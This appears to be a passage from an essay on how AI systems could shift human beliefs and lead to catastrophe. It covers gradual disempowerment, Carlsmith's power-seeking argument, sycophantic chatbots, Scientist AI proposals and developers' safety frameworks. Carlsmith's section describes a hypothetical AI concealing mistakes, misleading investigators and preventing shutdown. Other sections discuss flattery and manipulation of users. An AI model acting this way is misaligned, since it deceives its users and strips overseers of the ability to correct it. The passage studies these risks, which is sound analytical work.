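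People may come to rely on these systems even when they have a good alternative. Guingrich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schneiders and colleagues in which members of the public could tell a language model's legal advice from a lawyer's but still favoured the model's. Whether such a preference is a mistake depends on how good the advice is. Nobody has yet followed a large group for years to find out whether people who rely on AI end up with more accurate beliefs than similar people who don't, or whether they gradually stop checking what it tells them.

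### Catastrophes that no system intends

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without people. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has a reason to educate its citizens and keep their support. If AI systems did most of the work and their profits paid most of the taxes, that reason would weaken. People could permanently lose their influence over society, and eventually their ability to meet basic needs, without any AI system having sought power.

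The argument about culture is the most relevant to belief. Until now, every ideology has needed people to hold it and pass it on. One that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which put a rough limit on how harmful ideologies could become. AI systems that create, select and spread ideas could remove that limit. They could also test new versions of a conspiracy theory much faster than people can learn to recognise them.

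People would presumably object to losing control, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to weaken this opposition by shaping policy and public opinion. Dependence on AI for beliefs would make opposition harder still, because many people would be learning about the change from the systems causing it.

The argument relies on a forecast that AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role. Beliefs matter less in it than wages and bargaining power, whose loss accounts for most of the influence people lose. Some of the acts along the way are deliberate, such as a company's lobbying. Even with these qualifications, the argument supports the claim that no human or machine has to intend the final outcome.

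Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. She argues that smaller harms could accumulate until society can no longer recover from a shock, much as individual greenhouse gas emissions add up to a changed climate. This would be another way for an existential catastrophe to happen, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Writers on existential risk have usually imagined one decisive event.

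Kasirzadeh's main example is set in 2040, when fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals attack power grids through household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For instance, a government that needs public cooperation during a cyberattack won't get it if nobody believes official announcements. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate where the point of collapse lies, and her scenario contains many people with bad intentions. It supports the claim that a catastrophe needs no single planner, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe could happen without any planning.

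People could also do all the planning themselves. An intelligence agency might have a system that writes extraordinarily persuasive messages but has no aims of its own. Officials would choose the target country, decide when to act, and tell the system what to persuade people there to believe. Of the four sources of influence, only instruction is needed. Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, also had no aims of its own and served those of the people who deployed it. The agency would still face limits that an autonomous system might escape. Officials can supervise only so many operations at once, and they have to communicate with one another, which creates evidence that investigators could find.

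### The case for worrying about planners

Joe Carlsmith gives the AI system's own planning a much larger role. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power. These systems also make and carry out plans based on a model of the world that is reasonably accurate about what gaining and keeping power would achieve. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which sets out his claims, lists persuasion and manipulation among the tasks that bring power.

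A system with all three properties could work out that money, computing power or freedom from interference would help it achieve almost any objective. It could then conceal its mistakes, mislead the people investigating it or prevent them from switching it off. Carlsmith estimated the chance of such an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, but he called the figure highly unstable and later raised it to more than 10%.

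An error that nobody directs doesn't adapt to resist correction in this way. If models' habit of flattering voters began to damage elections, developers could retrain the models. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that a catastrophe requires no hostile intention, but they want a separate argument for each step from an initial failure to a permanent loss. For example, handing decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people as long as they can still take those decisions back.

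This is a good reply to anyone who infers permanent disaster directly from widespread error. But people can correct an error only if they notice it, and a false belief feels much like a true one to the person who holds it. The Claude users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated those conversations favourably. OpenAI caught its flattering update within days because the change was sudden and crude. A gradual drift across every major chatbot would be much harder to notice.

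Qiu and colleagues' threshold helps show what the two sides disagree about. Errors that nobody defends persist above the threshold, while below it new evidence corrects them. An unplanned catastrophe would therefore need something other than a planner to make the errors permanent. People might have no independent way left to find out that something was wrong, or they might know and no longer have the power to act. Planning makes either condition more likely, because a planner can bring it about deliberately, but both can arise without planning.

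### Would removing agency limit influence?

If planning makes errors much harder to correct, developers could try to build capable systems that don't plan. In 2012 the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky proposed building tools, which work out an answer and display it, instead of agents that carry out plans. A navigation service is a tool in this sense, since it shows a route and leaves the driver to decide. Its forecasts can still change the traffic when drivers act on them.

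Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a more detailed proposal in 2025. One part of their "Scientist AI" would develop theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals in the world. Developers would train it to explain what people write instead of imitating or pleasing them. If this worked, the system should be less prone to flattery and to copying sales language from human writing, and it would have no plans for its users.

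A Scientist AI could still change beliefs on a large scale. People would have better reasons to trust it than to trust a chatbot known for flattery, so they would probably check it less. Its honesty also wouldn't protect users from the effects of their own questions. Someone who asked only for evidence that vaccines are dangerous would receive a true but one-sided selection, much like that from Chandra and colleagues' truthful sycophant. Leung and Urminsky, cited by Batista and Griffiths, found that people use search terms that reflect what they already suspect, such as "caffeine health risks", and don't notice the slant. A Scientist AI could add the contrary evidence, but only if its designers had decided that it should go beyond the question asked.

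Bagiński proposes withholding knowledge from his laboratory assistant so that it has no good model of human psychology. This would make planned manipulation difficult, because a planner has to predict how its audience will react. But selection could still find persuasive outputs, just as the charity's fundraising letter worked without containing a theory of guilt. Persuasion also doesn't depend mainly on psychology. Hackenburg and colleagues' models were most persuasive when they supplied facts, and they gained little from knowing about the participant. An assistant that knew nothing about people could still convince a thousand chemists that a toxic compound was safe, because they had good reason to trust its chemistry.

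Removing agency would help somewhat, because the system could no longer plan how to overcome people's resistance. But it would not provide the justified upper limit on influence that a bounded system needs, because that influence also depends on how many people rely on the system, how often they check it and what other sources they have.

Some of those things are easier to control than a model's inner workings. Suppose a hospital uses one diagnostic system for 10,000 patients a year, and doctors without access to it diagnose one patient in fifty again. If the system repeatedly makes a mistake that affects 5% of patients, about ten of the 200 second diagnoses should disagree with it. The doctors could discover the problem without knowing whether the mistake came from the training data, the reward or a plan. The check could fail if the doctors had learned medicine from the same system, because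 they might make the same mistake.

### What developers count as a severe risk

Developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks that list the capabilities that call for extra testing or safeguards. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories. The April 2025 version dropped it, and OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

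Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to the critical capabilities in its own framework. A model reaches that threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. The threshold fits the case of the intelligence agency with its persuasive software much better than an unplanned drift towards flattery, in which nobody is misusing the model.

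OpenAI's 2025 criteria have a similar gap. Under them, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is severe, measurable, and either instantaneous or irremediable, among other requirements. A slow change in what millions of people believe is not instantaneous, so it could qualify only if it were irremediable. Kulveit and colleagues and their critics disagree about whether anyone could remedy such a change, so the framework leaves out gradual influence unless one already accepts the more pessimistic view.

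OpenAI still has some commitments on the subject. It signed the European Union's Code of Practice, which requires it to assess harmful manipulation, and in October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. Emotional reliance is only part of the problem, because someone can believe whatever a chatbot tells them without feeling attached to it. To measure epistemic dependence, a developer could recruit volunteers, put occasional errors into the answers they receive, count how many they catch, and repeat the test after a year of regular use.
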